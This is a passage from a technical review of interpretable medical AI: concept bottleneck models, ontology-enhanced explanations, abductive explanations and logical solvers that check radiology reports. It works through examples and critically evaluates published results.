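The encoder scores a nodule 0.9 for spiculation and 0.4 and 0.1 for the other two concepts. The total is −2 + 2.7 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 1.0, which gives a probability of 73%. A radiologist opens the scan, sees that the "spikes" are a blood vessel passing the nodule, and sets spiculation to 0. The total becomes −2 + 0 + 0.6 − 0.3 = −1.7 and the probability drops to 15%. With a cut-off of 50%, the classification changes from malignant to benign.

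How well this works depends on how the predictor was trained. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.6 for spiculated nodules and 0.4 for smooth ones. A sequentially trained predictor, which is trained on these outputs, would need a weight of 15 instead of 3 to separate them as far as outputs of 1 and 0. If the radiologist then changes a 0.6 to 0, the total drops by 9, although the two kinds of nodule differed by only 3 in training. An independently trained predictor is trained on zeros and ones, so the radiologist's 0 is a value it has already seen.

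The knee results show the same trade-off. Independent training had a slightly higher error than the other methods without corrections, but the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected. Correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, however, corrections slightly increased the error. Corrections also helped less when f was a weighted sum than when it was a small neural network, which Koh and colleagues could not explain. This is a drawback because a reader can follow the weighted sum but not the network. Good accuracy on concepts and answers therefore doesn't guarantee that corrections will work, so an auditor should test them directly.

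These corrections came from the dataset's labels, but real readers make mistakes. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of fictional robots whose type depends on their body parts through a known rule. A bottleneck model classified 84.5% of them correctly, and unlimited perfect corrections raised this to 92.0%. They also simulated an expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time. Accuracy reached 88.6% when this expert could change at most one concept per robot, but only 86.0% with no limit. At that level of skill, asking the expert only about the concept most likely to change the answer is better than allowing unlimited corrections.

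### Replacing the weights with rules

The predictor f can also be a rule, such as "if the nodule is spiculated and not calcified, report it as suspicious". With a cut-off of 0.5 for each concept, the nodule above meets the rule before the correction but not afterwards. The rule does not use lobulation, and any calcified nodule fails it. In the weighted version, calcification only counts against malignancy, and a strong enough weight on another concept could outweigh it. The drawback of the rule is that scores of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite conclusions.

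No weighted sum of concepts can express some conditions, such as that an arctic fox has white fur or brown fur but not both. *LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) places a layer of logic gates between the concepts and the answer. Each gate combines two concepts using one of 16 logical operations, which is selected during training and computed with a fuzzy formula like those in the previous section. "One or the other but not both" becomes a + b − 2ab, so scores of 0.9 for white and 0.2 for brown give 0.74, while 0.9 for each gives 0.18. A weighted sum of the gates' outputs then produces the answer, so each rule contributes to it but none determines it alone.

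The gates raised accuracy on birds from 75.2% to 81.1%. On artificial images made from known rules, the model recovered the rules exactly. But on the standard photograph datasets, pairing the concepts at random worked as well as learning which to pair, so many different lists of rules must fit those data about equally well. An auditor can use a learned rule to see how this model computes its answer, but the rule is weak evidence about birds or diseases.

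Sometimes experts have already written the rules. Doctors use the RANO criteria to judge from brain scans whether a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, is responding to treatment. *TRACE* (Tarek, Saber and colleagues, 2026) bases its bottleneck on these criteria. The network estimates the tumour's size on two scans, and fixed formulas compute the percentage change and compare it with the thresholds. Growth from 10 to 15 cm³ is a 50% increase, which is above the 40% threshold for progression. If a doctor corrects the second volume to 13 cm³, the program recomputes the increase as 30% and removes the progression flag. In a model that predicts each concept separately, the old flag could remain after the doctor corrected the volume.

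The final step in TRACE is still a small neural network, which also receives learned vectors that may contain information beyond the measurements. Even with written thresholds, the system was not accurate, with an average F1 of 0.48 across the four response categories on 361 pairs of scans.

In other fields, an ontology can provide similar structure by naming the concepts and defining which combinations are allowed. For example, a mole's pigment network is absent, typical or atypical, so setting one of these to 1 must set the other two to 0. The parent-child rules from the previous section also apply to concepts. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) checks whether "building" is active whenever "school" is. Other links between concepts are only statistical. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how a model can hold the corrected concepts fixed and update the rest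 using them and the image.

Expert knowledge built into f can also do harm. Skirzyński and colleagues constrained their model so that knees could not count as evidence against one robot type, although knees did matter in the true rule. The constraint looked reasonable because both types can have knees and the encoder detected them no better than chance. Accuracy before corrections went up, so a routine accuracy check would have approved the constraint, but the gain from correcting every concept shrank from about 8 points to 1 or 2.

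### Short rules for skin lesions

A doctor checking a model with 28 concepts has 28 scores to review. In *NeRD*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) try to cut this to the few findings that matter for each case, without hand-written diagnostic rules. Their method, Neuro-Symbolic Rule Distillation, has three steps.

First, the gate layer from LogicCBMs learns rules from the concept labels, and the program assigns each rule to a diagnosis according to its weights. Second, for each training image, the program takes the rules for the known diagnosis and keeps those that the image's labels satisfy. It then joins and simplifies them. Suppose three rules remain for a melanoma (an invented case):

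- atypical pigment network and no regular streaks
- atypical pigment network and no typical pigment network
- blue-white veil or irregular dots

The program keeps one copy of "atypical pigment network" and drops "no typical pigment network", which follows from it. If the lesion has a veil but no irregular dots, the third rule reduces to the veil. That leaves an atypical network, a blue-white veil and no regular streaks. In the third step, a template turns these into a short text that lists the findings present, the findings absent and the diagnosis. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a language model that accepts images, to write such texts for new images.

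The rules run only while the program prepares the training texts. For a new patient, the language model writes both the findings and the diagnosis, and no logic program derives the diagnosis from the findings. Yang and colleagues call the chains "ontology-grounded", but domain structure enters the method mainly through the concept names and the groups of mutually exclusive values, while the rules come from data.

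They tested the method on two public datasets. The task is to decide whether a lesion is a melanoma in Derm7pt (395 test cases) and whether a skin condition is malignant in Fitzpatrick17k (644 test cases). WISE is an earlier method that picks concepts with decision trees.

| Method | Derm7pt accuracy | F1 | Concept accuracy | Fitzpatrick17k accuracy | F1 | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
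| Image network, no concepts | 81.8% | 55.0% | – | 88.0% | 55.0% | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 79.5% | 50.9% | 75.0% | 88.4% | 52.8% | 79.7% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 79.0% | 34.7% | 78.8% | 76.9% | 13.9% | 91.6% |
| Joint LogicCBM | 79.8% | 58.3% | 62.8% | 87.7% | 55.9% | 69.0% |
| WISE | 77.7% | 43.6% | 57.1% | 86.7% | 56.1% | 85.9% |
| NeRD | 80.8% | 60.0% | 76.8% | 88.7% | 61.7% | 94.1% |

The differences in accuracy are small. On Derm7pt, NeRD classified four more lesions correctly than the joint LogicCBM and four fewer than the plain image network. Its lead in F1 is more convincing. The concept scores are not quite comparable, because NeRD is scored only on the six or so concepts it mentions, while a bottleneck model is scored on every concept.

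For the expert evaluation, dermatology-trained raters read anonymous texts without the images and judged how likely each lesion was to be malignant. Three raters covered Derm7pt and two covered Fitzpatrick17k. Each rater received eight cases in four versions, shuffled together. Confident judgements scored 2 points if correct and -2 if wrong, hesitant ones scored 1 or -1, and "uncertain" scored 0.

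| Text shown to the raters | Derm7pt, mean score | Fitzpatrick17k, mean score |
|---|---|---|
| All labelled concepts | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| WISE | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| NeRD | 1.17 | 0.94 |
| NeRD with one or two concepts removed | 0.83 | 0.31 |

The drop after removing a concept or two suggests that the short lists contain few unnecessary concepts. But the study is tiny. On Fitzpatrick17k, each version received 16 ratings, so NeRD's lead over the full list totals 2 points, which one rater could produce by moving from "uncertain" to "confident" on a single text. The texts also came from training cases, for which the program had the true diagnosis and concept labels. The raters judged whether the selected facts point to the right diagnosis, but did not judge the texts that the language model writes about new patients.

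Yang and colleagues also simulated corrections on Derm7pt, in cases where both the diagnosis and at least one concept were wrong. For NeRD, they replaced the false statements and had the language model diagnose again. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.8% with 2.26 corrections per case, while a sequential bottleneck's accuracy rose from 79.0% to 83.0% with 6.56. NeRD saves effort, but only about 20 of its 73 wrong diagnoses became right, and a doctor would not know in advance which cases to correct.

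### A lung-nodule model that hardly uses its concepts

Ali, Iftikhar and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Scale Hybrid Concept Bottleneck Network for Explainable 3D Lung Nodule Malignancy Classification*, trained a model on LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of CT scans in which radiologists rated each nodule. The model predicts eight concepts, but it also scores the image directly. Its total is the direct score plus a weighted score from the concepts. On 158 test nodules, it reached an AUC of 0.94.

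Results were mixed for the six concepts rated from 1 to 5. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and gives larger disagreements more weight. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Concept | Exact rating | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtlety (how hard the nodule is to see) | 48.7% | 88.0% | 0.57 |
| Spiculation | 64.6% | 91.1% | 0.52 |
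| Lobulation | 62.0% | 91.1% | 0.42 |
| Margin | 45.6% | 84.2% | 0.38 |
| Texture | 61.4% | 84.2% | 0.23 |
| Sphericity | 46.8% | 93.7% | 0.19 |

Sphericity has the highest within-one-point accuracy but the lowest kappa. This can happen when most nodules have similar ratings, because a guess near the middle of those ratings is rarely far off.

The other two concepts are categories. For internal structure, which can be soft tissue, fluid, fat or air, accuracy was 100%. But all the test nodules belonged to one class, so always predicting that class would also score 100%. The test does not show whether the model could recognise the other three classes.

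Calcification has six classes, four of which occurred in the test. Accuracy was 89.87%, or 142 of 158 nodules. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share found in each class so that rare classes count as much as common ones, was only 44.93%. A model that found 95% of one class, 85% of another and none of the other two would score about the same. This should worry an auditor because the pattern of calcification can help a radiologist judge that a nodule is benign, and the model may be missing the unusual patterns. For a concept like this, the auditor needs the number of cases and the share found for each class.

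Ali and colleagues then tested whether the concepts affected the answer. They replaced the concept scores with zeros, averages, scores from other patients and the radiologists' own ratings. None of the 158 classifications changed, and the largest average shift in probability was a quarter of a percentage point. If a radiologist corrected the spiculation score in this model, the displayed score would change but the diagnosis would stay almost exactly the same. They therefore call it a "hybrid concept-guided model" rather than a strict bottleneck.

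Training on concepts still seemed to help the image path, since validation AUC fell from 0.952 to 0.906 without it, though in a single training run. A version that predicted from concepts alone reached 0.944. At the same sensitivity, it correctly cleared 92 of 114 benign nodules, compared with 102 for the full model. The ten extra false alarms are a real drawback, but this version has to base its predictions on the concepts.

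The model in *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks* (Tushar, Adamo and Rubin, 2026) predicts only from eight concepts and the nodule's size, so every step can be checked and correcting a concept changes the result. But the prediction depends mostly on the nodule's diameter, and the concepts add little. The better of two encoders explained 17% of the variation in radiologists' spiculation ratings and almost none in their calcification ratings. At a second hospital, the model's AUC was 0.73, the same as for size alone. Raising spiculation from a low to a high value increased the predicted risk by 3 percentage points on average.

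### Labels, disagreement and missing concepts

Someone has to label every concept in every training case. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on concept models and found that 72 used the same bird dataset. The medical datasets are often small or depend on subjective judgements. The knee results suggest that good concept labels can partly offset the labelling work by reducing the number of cases the model needs.

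Experts also disagree. Suppose three radiologists rate one nodule's spiculation 2, 3 and 5, and another's 3, 3 and 4. Both average 3.33, although the readers disagree much more about the first. Ali and colleagues keep the difference by training on the share of readers who went above each point on the scale:

| Ratings | Above 1 | Above 2 | Above 3 | Above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
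| 3, 3, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

The model then adds these shares together before passing the concept to the final stage, so even perfect predictions would give 3.33 for both nodules. The disagreement affects training, but the final stage, which makes the diagnosis, doesn't receive it.

The diagnoses in this dataset are also opinions, so a correction that moves the model's answer closer to the recorded diagnosis moves it closer to what other radiologists thought of the scan. Ali and colleagues counted a nodule as benign if its average malignancy rating was 2 or less and as malignant if it was 4 or more. They left out the 1,558 of 2,664 nodules in between, where a doctor would most want help. All six malignant nodules that the model missed had an average rating of exactly 4, and four of those had been rated by only one radiologist.

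Evidence outside the listed concepts is harder to handle, because the reader has nothing to correct. In the robot experiment, one version of the concept list named only six of the ten foot shapes. With every listed concept corrected, the model was right on 92% of robots with familiar feet and 77% of those with unfamiliar ones. An ordinary network without concepts did about 2 points better overall. A lung model with only the three concepts in the worked example would have the same difficulty with a nodule whose only warning sign was rapid growth.

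Designers often respond by adding a path around the concepts, as Ali and colleagues did. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes a family of such models. The extra path does not guarantee better answers. Skirzyński and colleagues tried three models that pass on additional image information, and none beat the ordinary network when foot shapes were missing. The path also weakens every correction, because a radiologist can set spiculation to zero while the image of the spikes still reaches the answer through it. Removing the path helps, but the concept scores can still carry information beyond what their names describe, which researchers call concept leakage.

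## How can an ontology improve the explanation of a model that is already trained?

Hospitals and utilities often need to explain a model that they already use and cannot rebuild around named concepts. An ontology can supply the vocabulary of the explanation, set its level of detail and add background facts, but it cannot change what the model computes.

Confalonieri and Guizzardi, in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explanations for Neuro-symbolic AI*, describe three roles for ontologies in explanation and name the main difficulty with each:

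- Reference modelling: the ontology gives different teams one agreed description of a domain, or of explanations themselves, so they can share and reuse parts. The experts first have to agree on what to include and in how much detail.
- Common-sense reasoning: the ontology supplies context that the data lack, for example that a pacemaker is a medical device. Someone has to match the model's data to the ontology's terms.
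- Knowledge refinement and complexity management: a program can use the ontology to make an explanation more general or more specific, so that a doctor and a patient get different versions. The existing techniques for this still need adapting to explanations.

### A decision tree in more general terms

Trepan is an algorithm that explains a neural network by growing a decision tree to imitate it, much as power engineers extract rules from models of grid stability. Researchers call such a stand-in a surrogate. Trepan builds it in four steps:

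1. The program has the network classify the training cases, and uses the network's answers in place of the true ones.
2. It looks for the feature that best separates those answers. The measure is information gain, gain(X) = H(S) − Σ (|Sⱼ| / |S|) × H(Sⱼ). Here S is the set of cases, Sⱼ is the part of it with the j-th value of feature X, and H is entropy, which for two answers runs from 0 (all the same) to 1 (evenly split).
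3. It splits the cases on that feature and repeats step 2 on each branch. It also generates new cases for the network to classify, so that it doesn't run short of data deep in the tree.
4. It stops when each branch contains almost only one answer or the tree reaches a size limit.

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, expected people to find a tree easier to follow if it used more general concepts. Their version, Trepan Reloaded, multiplies each gain by a measure of generality:

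adjusted gain(X) = gain(X) × log(n) / log(N),

where n is the number of concepts in the ontology that fall under X, and N is the total number of concepts. Their small example ontology for loans has 13. Gender has four under it, namely itself, male, female and the empty concept that logicians put at the bottom of every hierarchy, so its factor is log 4 / log 13 = 0.54. A feature with no subtypes has two, itself and the empty concept, and a factor of 0.27. If gender had a gain of 0.10 and the other feature 0.15 (invented figures), the adjusted gains would be 0.054 and 0.041. The program would split on gender, although the other feature separates the network's answers better.

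A feature that is missing from the ontology gets an adjusted gain of zero. The ontology for the loan experiment had no entry for credit history or education, so the new trees could not use either, and the small tree split first on gender. Gender may come first because the ontology ranks it as a general concept rather than because the network gives it much weight, which matters to a reader checking for sex discrimination.

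The usual quality check is fidelity, the share of cases on which the tree gives the same answer as the network. It was 92.7% for ordinary loan trees and 92.6% for those built with the ontology. For heart disease, it fell from 89.2% to 88.2% with the ontology. The two kinds of loan tree match the network almost equally often but give different reasons, so fidelity cannot show which reasons are the network's.

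The user study found that people followed the new trees better. Confalonieri and colleagues recruited 63 students, friends and acquaintances, of whom 28 had a PhD and 47 knew something about decision trees. About half were given trees about loans, and the other half trees about heart disease. Participants saw small, medium and large versions of new and old trees without knowing which were new.

| Task | Correct answers | Average time | Confidence (1 to 5) |
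|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case using the tree | 87% → 94% | 43 s → 24 s | 4.38 → 4.56 |
| Judge a statement about the tree | 78% → 90% | 28 s → 21 s | 4.10 → 4.36 |
| Say what would change the decision | 49% → 67% | 117 s → 58 s | – |

In the first two tasks, the advantage remained after the analysis controlled for the trees' size and branching. However, the study used only twelve trees in total, so quirks of particular trees could explain part of the advantage. The study also scored answers against the tree rather than the network, so a participant who concluded from the tree that credit history makes no difference would be marked correct even if the network uses it.

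### What a neuron responds to

A surrogate treats the network as a sealed box. Concept induction looks inside and tries to describe single neurons. It starts from a set P of images that strongly activate a neuron, a set N of images that barely activate it, and a knowledge base K. The program searches for a class expression E, which is a description in the ontology's terms, such that K entails E for every image in P and for no image in N. If nothing separates the sets perfectly, the program ranks the candidates by coverage:

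coverage(E) = (images in P that fit E + images in N that do not) / (all images in P and N).

Here is a small invented case with six chest films:

| Film | Labels | Neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pacemaker | Active |
| 2 | Central line | Active |
| 3 | Chest tube, pneumonia | Active |
| 4 | Pneumonia | Quiet |
| 5 | Enlarged heart | Quiet |
| 6 | None | Quiet |

"Shows a pacemaker" fits one active film and none of the quiet ones, so its coverage is (1 + 3)/6 = 0.67. "Shows pneumonia" reaches (1 + 2)/6 = 0.5. If the ontology states that pacemakers, central lines and chest tubes are all medical devices, the program can also try "shows a medical device", a label no annotator wrote, which has a coverage of 1. That match would worry a reviewer, because a device is evidence of treatment and the neuron may be helping the model recognise patients already receiving care. The result still depends on the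 annotators' labels. If an annotator overlooked a central line on film 6, the program would treat that film as having no device.

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, tried this on a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. They linked the objects labelled in the photographs to about 2 million classes from Wikipedia. For each of 64 neurons in a late layer, they put the photographs that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum in P, and those that activated it to 20% or less in N. The best expression for one neuron was "cross_walk".

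They then tested the labels on new pictures from Google Images. Of 186 pictures found by searching for crosswalks, 165 (88.7%) activated the neuron, compared with 28.9% of pictures found with the other labels. They accepted a label if at least 80% of the pictures found with it activated its neuron, and 20 of the 64 neurons passed. In a second test on pictures they had held back, 19 of the 20 responded significantly more strongly to pictures for their own label.

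GPT-4, given similar lists of objects, produced labels that passed both tests for 25 neurons, but only 12 of those labels were distinct, compared with 19 for concept induction. Concept induction described no more neurons than GPT-4, but its labels were more varied and a reader can retrace its search.

Even a confirmed label can be misleading. In a collection with few crosswalks, most of the pictures that activate the "cross_walk" neuron would show something else. A label also describes only what activates a neuron. A researcher who wants to know how the neuron affects the model's output has to change its activation and see whether the output changes.

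Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, applied the method to networks that may have learned the background instead of the plant. In earlier tests on one dataset, networks told crops from weeds with 86% to 92% accuracy from patches of 20 by 20 pixels, most of which showed little or no plant. Random guessing would be 50% accurate, although an uneven mix of classes explains some of the difference.

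The 2026 study described such patches by their measured texture, edges and colour. Of 48,013 pairings of a neuron with a visual feature, 27.4% held up on new images. The rate was 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deepest layers, which are closest to the output. The rate was higher for sugarcane (40.5%), where the networks relied moderately on background, than for cassava (19.2%), where they relied on it heavily. An auditor therefore cannot judge how much a model depends on background by counting the neurons that have a good description.

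### The fewest facts that guarantee a prediction

Abductive explanation is the technical name for the kind with a logical guarantee that Létoffé and colleagues describe. For a patient v with prediction c, a set X of features qualifies if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then model(x) = c,

and if the guarantee fails as soon as any feature leaves X. A solver, which is a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, checks the guarantee by looking for a counterexample.

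"Every input" includes patients who could never exist, and covering them can make the explanation longer than necessary. For example, a model might raise an alert if at least two of pneumonia, lung opacity and fever are present. The last column applies the earlier rule that pneumonia implies lung opacity.

| Pneumonia | Opacity | Fever | Alert | Possible under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
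| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | No | No | No | Yes |

The model raises an alert for a patient with pneumonia and an opacity but no fever. Without the rule, the explanation is "pneumonia and opacity", because a patient with pneumonia and nothing else would get no alert. The rule excludes that patient, and the model raises an alert in both remaining rows with pneumonia, so the explanation shrinks to "pneumonia".

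The rule also improves the explanation of what would have prevented the alert. Without the rule, the program could output "no opacity", which describes a patient who has pneumonia without an opacity. The rule excludes that combination, so the program has to output "no pneumonia", which describes a patient who can exist.

In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) add background rules φ to the definition by requiring the guarantee only for inputs that satisfy φ. They prove that every explanation found without the rules contains one that is valid with them, so the rules can allow a shorter explanation but never require a longer one. Explanations of what would change the prediction can stay the same or get longer, because some of the shorter ones describe impossible cases.

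In their experiments, the smallest explanations for neural networks that predict income fell from 7.5 features to 3.0 on average, and those for reoffending data fell from 7.0 to 4.0. The reduction was smallest for a tree-based model of lending, from 1.99 to 1.80. The neural networks were tiny, with at most 64 units in a layer and heavily simplified arithmetic. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reports efficient methods for decision trees and several other simple models, but also reports that formal explanation does not scale to neural networks in practice.

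The guarantee depends on the rules being correct. Yu and colleagues extracted their rules from the training data, almost 2,000 per dataset on average, rather than taking them from experts. The average rule held for more than 99% of new cases, so there were still exceptions. In the example, a patient with early pneumonia but no opacity or fever would get no alert, although according to the short explanation pneumonia guarantees one.

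Yu and colleagues therefore also report which rules an explanation needs. Their program removes the rules one at a time, and restores and lists a rule only if the guarantee fails without it. The explanation then becomes "pneumonia guarantees the alert, provided that pneumonia always comes with an opacity", and a radiologist can object to that condition.

Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, found that rules can also lead an explanation to cite features that the model never uses. To adapt their example to the same three entries, suppose a model clears a patient whenever the pneumonia entry is absent and ignores the other two. Under the rule, a patient without an opacity cannot have pneumonia, so "no opacity" guarantees that the model clears the patient. This explanation is logically valid even though the model does not use the opacity entry.

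Their remedy is to prefer explanations that cover more of the possible cases. "No pneumonia" covers four of the six possible patients and "no opacity" covers only two of those four, so they prefer "no pneumonia". This preference makes explanations much harder to compute. Working from a sample of cases makes the computation easier, but the explanations may then be inconsistent across cases.

An explanation can still cover a model's decisions without naming anything the model uses. Imagine a model that raises an alert for pneumonia or oedema, and a rule that an opacity is present exactly when one of those two is. "Opacity" then covers every alert, so Cooper and Amgoud's criterion would prefer it to "pneumonia" even if the model never reads the opacity entry. The list of rules from Yu and colleagues gives a warning here, because an explanation made up only of unused features needs at least one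 rule to hold, unless the model always gives the same answer.

### From feature weights to a clinical narrative

*NEURON* (Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues, 2026) uses an ontology both to improve a model's predictions and to explain them. The model predicts which patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital. The data cover 13,659 cases, including 2,103 deaths, and come from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of intensive care records from a Boston hospital.

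The basic models use 18 measurements from the first 24 hours in intensive care, such as age, blood pressure and urine output. NEURON adds information from SNOMED CT, the clinical terminology described in the first section. It turns each SNOMED concept into a list of numbers, with similar lists for concepts that are close together in the hierarchy. It then combines the lists for each admission into 32 numbers. It also counts how many of the patient's codes fall into each broad category.

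| Model | AUC, measurements only | AUC, with SNOMED CT |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Neural network | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The range rose from 0.71–0.74 to 0.74–0.77, and the gain was statistically significant for all four models. However, the gain may not have come from the ontology's structure, because the enriched models also received the patient's clinical codes and the experiment had no version that used the codes without the hierarchy. The codes cover the whole admission, so if staff entered some of them after the first day, part of the improvement would not be available when a doctor needs an early prediction. After enrichment, XGBoost, the best model by AUC, identified 18% of the deaths at its cut-off, down from 20%.

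To explain a prediction, NEURON computes SHAP weights and passes them to a language model, together with the measurements, SNOMED terms, thresholds from the medical literature and the patient's notes. The language model writes a short account, for example that high blood urea and low urine output suggest a problem affecting both heart and kidneys. The 32 numbers from SNOMED have no individual meaning, so the system merges them into a single unnamed factor. The account therefore cannot explain part of the ontology's contribution to the prediction.

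Chandrasekaran and colleagues generated the narrative 30 times with the patient's data held fixed, and compared it with a plain text version of the SHAP weights. A second language model scored both from 0 to 1:

| Score | SHAP text | NEURON narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average | 0.558 | 0.807 |

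The paper calls these scores "human-aligned", but no clinician took part. The headline improvement from 0.558 to 0.807 comes almost entirely from readability. Faithfulness rose by less than 0.01, far less than the variation between runs. The faithfulness score also measures only whether the text matched the inputs and weights given to the judge. If the SHAP weights misrepresent the model, as in the four-row example in the first section, a narrative that repeats them accurately will misrepresent it too.

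A more mechanical check compared the narratives with a list of facts they should contain. The narratives gave the right name, value and direction of effect for about 72% of these facts, though some mismatches may have arisen because the program recomputed the weights for each check. The language models also invented details despite strict instructions. A smaller model sometimes wrote that the patient was receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, when neither was in the record. Chandrasekaran and colleagues plan a study with clinicians and recommend using the narratives alongside SHAP.

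### Does expert language make a bad explanation more convincing?

A doctor may question a list of weights but accept a fluent paragraph about kidney function, even if the paragraph is no more faithful to the model than the list. NEURON's scores are consistent with this concern, as is the loan tree, which made people faster and more confident while leaving out credit history. Neither experiment tests this directly. A direct test would show clinicians the same false explanation in technical and in medical wording and compare how often they reject each version.

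Confalonieri and colleagues argue that losing about one percentage point of fidelity is acceptable for a large gain in understanding. This argument is reasonable for a general introduction to a model, but weak when someone is contesting a decision, because average fidelity is little evidence that the tree gives the right reason for that person's decision.

Medical language also makes some errors easier to find. If an explanation wrongly says that a patient is receiving dobutamine, a nurse can look at the drip and see the mistake. But this check only catches false statements about the patient. "Urine output is low" may be true even if it had no influence on the prediction. NEURON's instructions forbid the language model to mention SHAP or the predictive model's internal workings, so readers of the final summary cannot tell which sentences describe what influenced the prediction and which add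 medical background.

Some ontology-based methods use expert vocabulary to make a claim about the model and also provide a way to test that claim. Dalal and colleagues could reject the label "cross_walk" if new pictures failed to activate the neuron, and a solver can search for a counterexample to an abductive explanation. A free-text narrative or a surrogate tree needs a separate test. For the loan model, an engineer could change only the credit history in a sample of applications and run the network again. If many decisions change, the ontology needs an entry for credit history before anyone uses the tree to explain a refusal.

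## How can a logical solver check what a model has written?

A language model that accepts images can draft a radiology report with findings, which describe the film, and an impression, which gives the diagnoses. Since both parts are text, a program can test whether the impression follows from the findings without access to the model or a correct report for comparison. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*, built such a test around Z3, a widely used solver.

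### Turning a report into a logical question

The method has four steps:

1. GPT-5.2 drafts a knowledge base from clinical guidelines, and clinicians correct it. Most of its rules give conditions that are sufficient for a diagnosis.
2. The model under test looks at an X-ray and writes the findings and the impression.
3. A second language model, GPT-OSS-20B, goes through a fixed list of possible findings. It marks a finding 1 if the report affirms it and 0 otherwise, whether the report denies the finding or never mentions it. A text-matching program picks out the diagnoses in the impression.
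4. For each diagnosis d that the knowledge base covers, Z3 tests whether these can all be true together: findings ∧ knowledge base ∧ not d.

The solver tests whether the findings and rules can all be true while the conclusion d is false. If they cannot, the findings and rules entail d. If they can, there is a possible case in which the findings and rules hold but d does not.

Here is an invented example with four rules:

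- A blunted costophrenic angle (the corner between the ribs and the diaphragm) means pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung.
- An enlarged heart shadow means cardiomegaly.
- A lung opacity without volume loss (shrinkage of part of the lung) means pneumonia.
- A visible pleural line means pneumothorax, which is air around the lung.

The findings read: "The left costophrenic angle is blunted. The heart shadow is enlarged. The lungs are clear." The impression reads: "Pleural effusion and pneumonia." The blunted angle and the enlarged heart get a 1, and everything else gets a 0.

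| Diagnosis | In the impression? | Can the findings, the rules and "not d" all be true? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | Yes | No, the blunted angle forces it | Supported |
| Pneumonia | Yes | Yes | Unsupported |
| Cardiomegaly | No | No, the enlarged shadow forces it | Missed |
| Pneumothorax | No | Yes | Correctly excluded |

Singh and colleagues also call the second outcome "hallucinated", but the test shows only that the findings do not entail the diagnosis, so the patient may still have pneumonia. Similarly, "correctly excluded" means only that the impression agrees with the findings, so the patient could still have a pneumothorax that the model overlooked.

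None of the four outcomes covers the case where the findings and rules contradict each other. Suppose someone adds two careless rules, that clear lungs mean a normal film and that a normal film excludes pleural effusion. The example report and the rules then imply both an effusion and its absence. Because the findings and rules can't all be true, whatever Z3 adds to them, every diagnosis in the impression is labelled "supported" and every other diagnosis "missed". Checking that the findings and rules are consistent before adding any diagnosis would catch this.

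A commercial checker from Amazon Web Services (AWS) does separate this case. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) describes how it tests chatbot answers against a company's written policies. AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding* lists seven possible results, including "impossible" for contradictory premises or rules, "invalid" for claims that contradict the policy, and "satisfiable" for claims that could be true or false depending on facts not given. In Singh and colleagues' scheme, both invalid and satisfiable claims would be "unsupported".

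For a satisfiable claim, the checker returns a counterexample that a reader can verify. In one example from An and colleagues, a visitor over 65 asks whether $35.40 is enough to enter a park in the low season, and a chatbot answers no. Two versions of Claude accepted that answer, but the solver found a way to pay. After a 25% discount and a $10 processing fee, the $37.50 admission comes to $38.125. The visitor can buy 15 credits for $9, use them in place of $15, and pay the other $23.125 in cash. With 10% tax, the total is $35.34.

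### What the test found in seven models

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on five collections of chest X-rays, with about 4,000 reports per model. The first two numeric columns show what the paper calls precision and recall, measured against what the findings entail.

| Model | Stated diagnoses that the findings support | Forced diagnoses that the impression states | Soundness | Completeness |
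|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 94.4% | 42.8% | 0.994 | 0.874 |
| MedGemma-27B | 78.5% | 71.1% | 0.981 | 0.972 |
| MedGemma-4B | 67.6% | 54.3% | 0.965 | 0.939 |
| Lingshu-32B | 61.8% | 42.9% | 0.964 | 0.922 |
| Lingshu-7B | 53.4% | 35.9% | 0.956 | 0.910 |
| Llava-Mistral-7B | 53.2% | 24.1% | 0.970 | 0.893 |
| Llava-Vicuna-7B | 47.5% | 20.0% | 0.956 | 0.839 |

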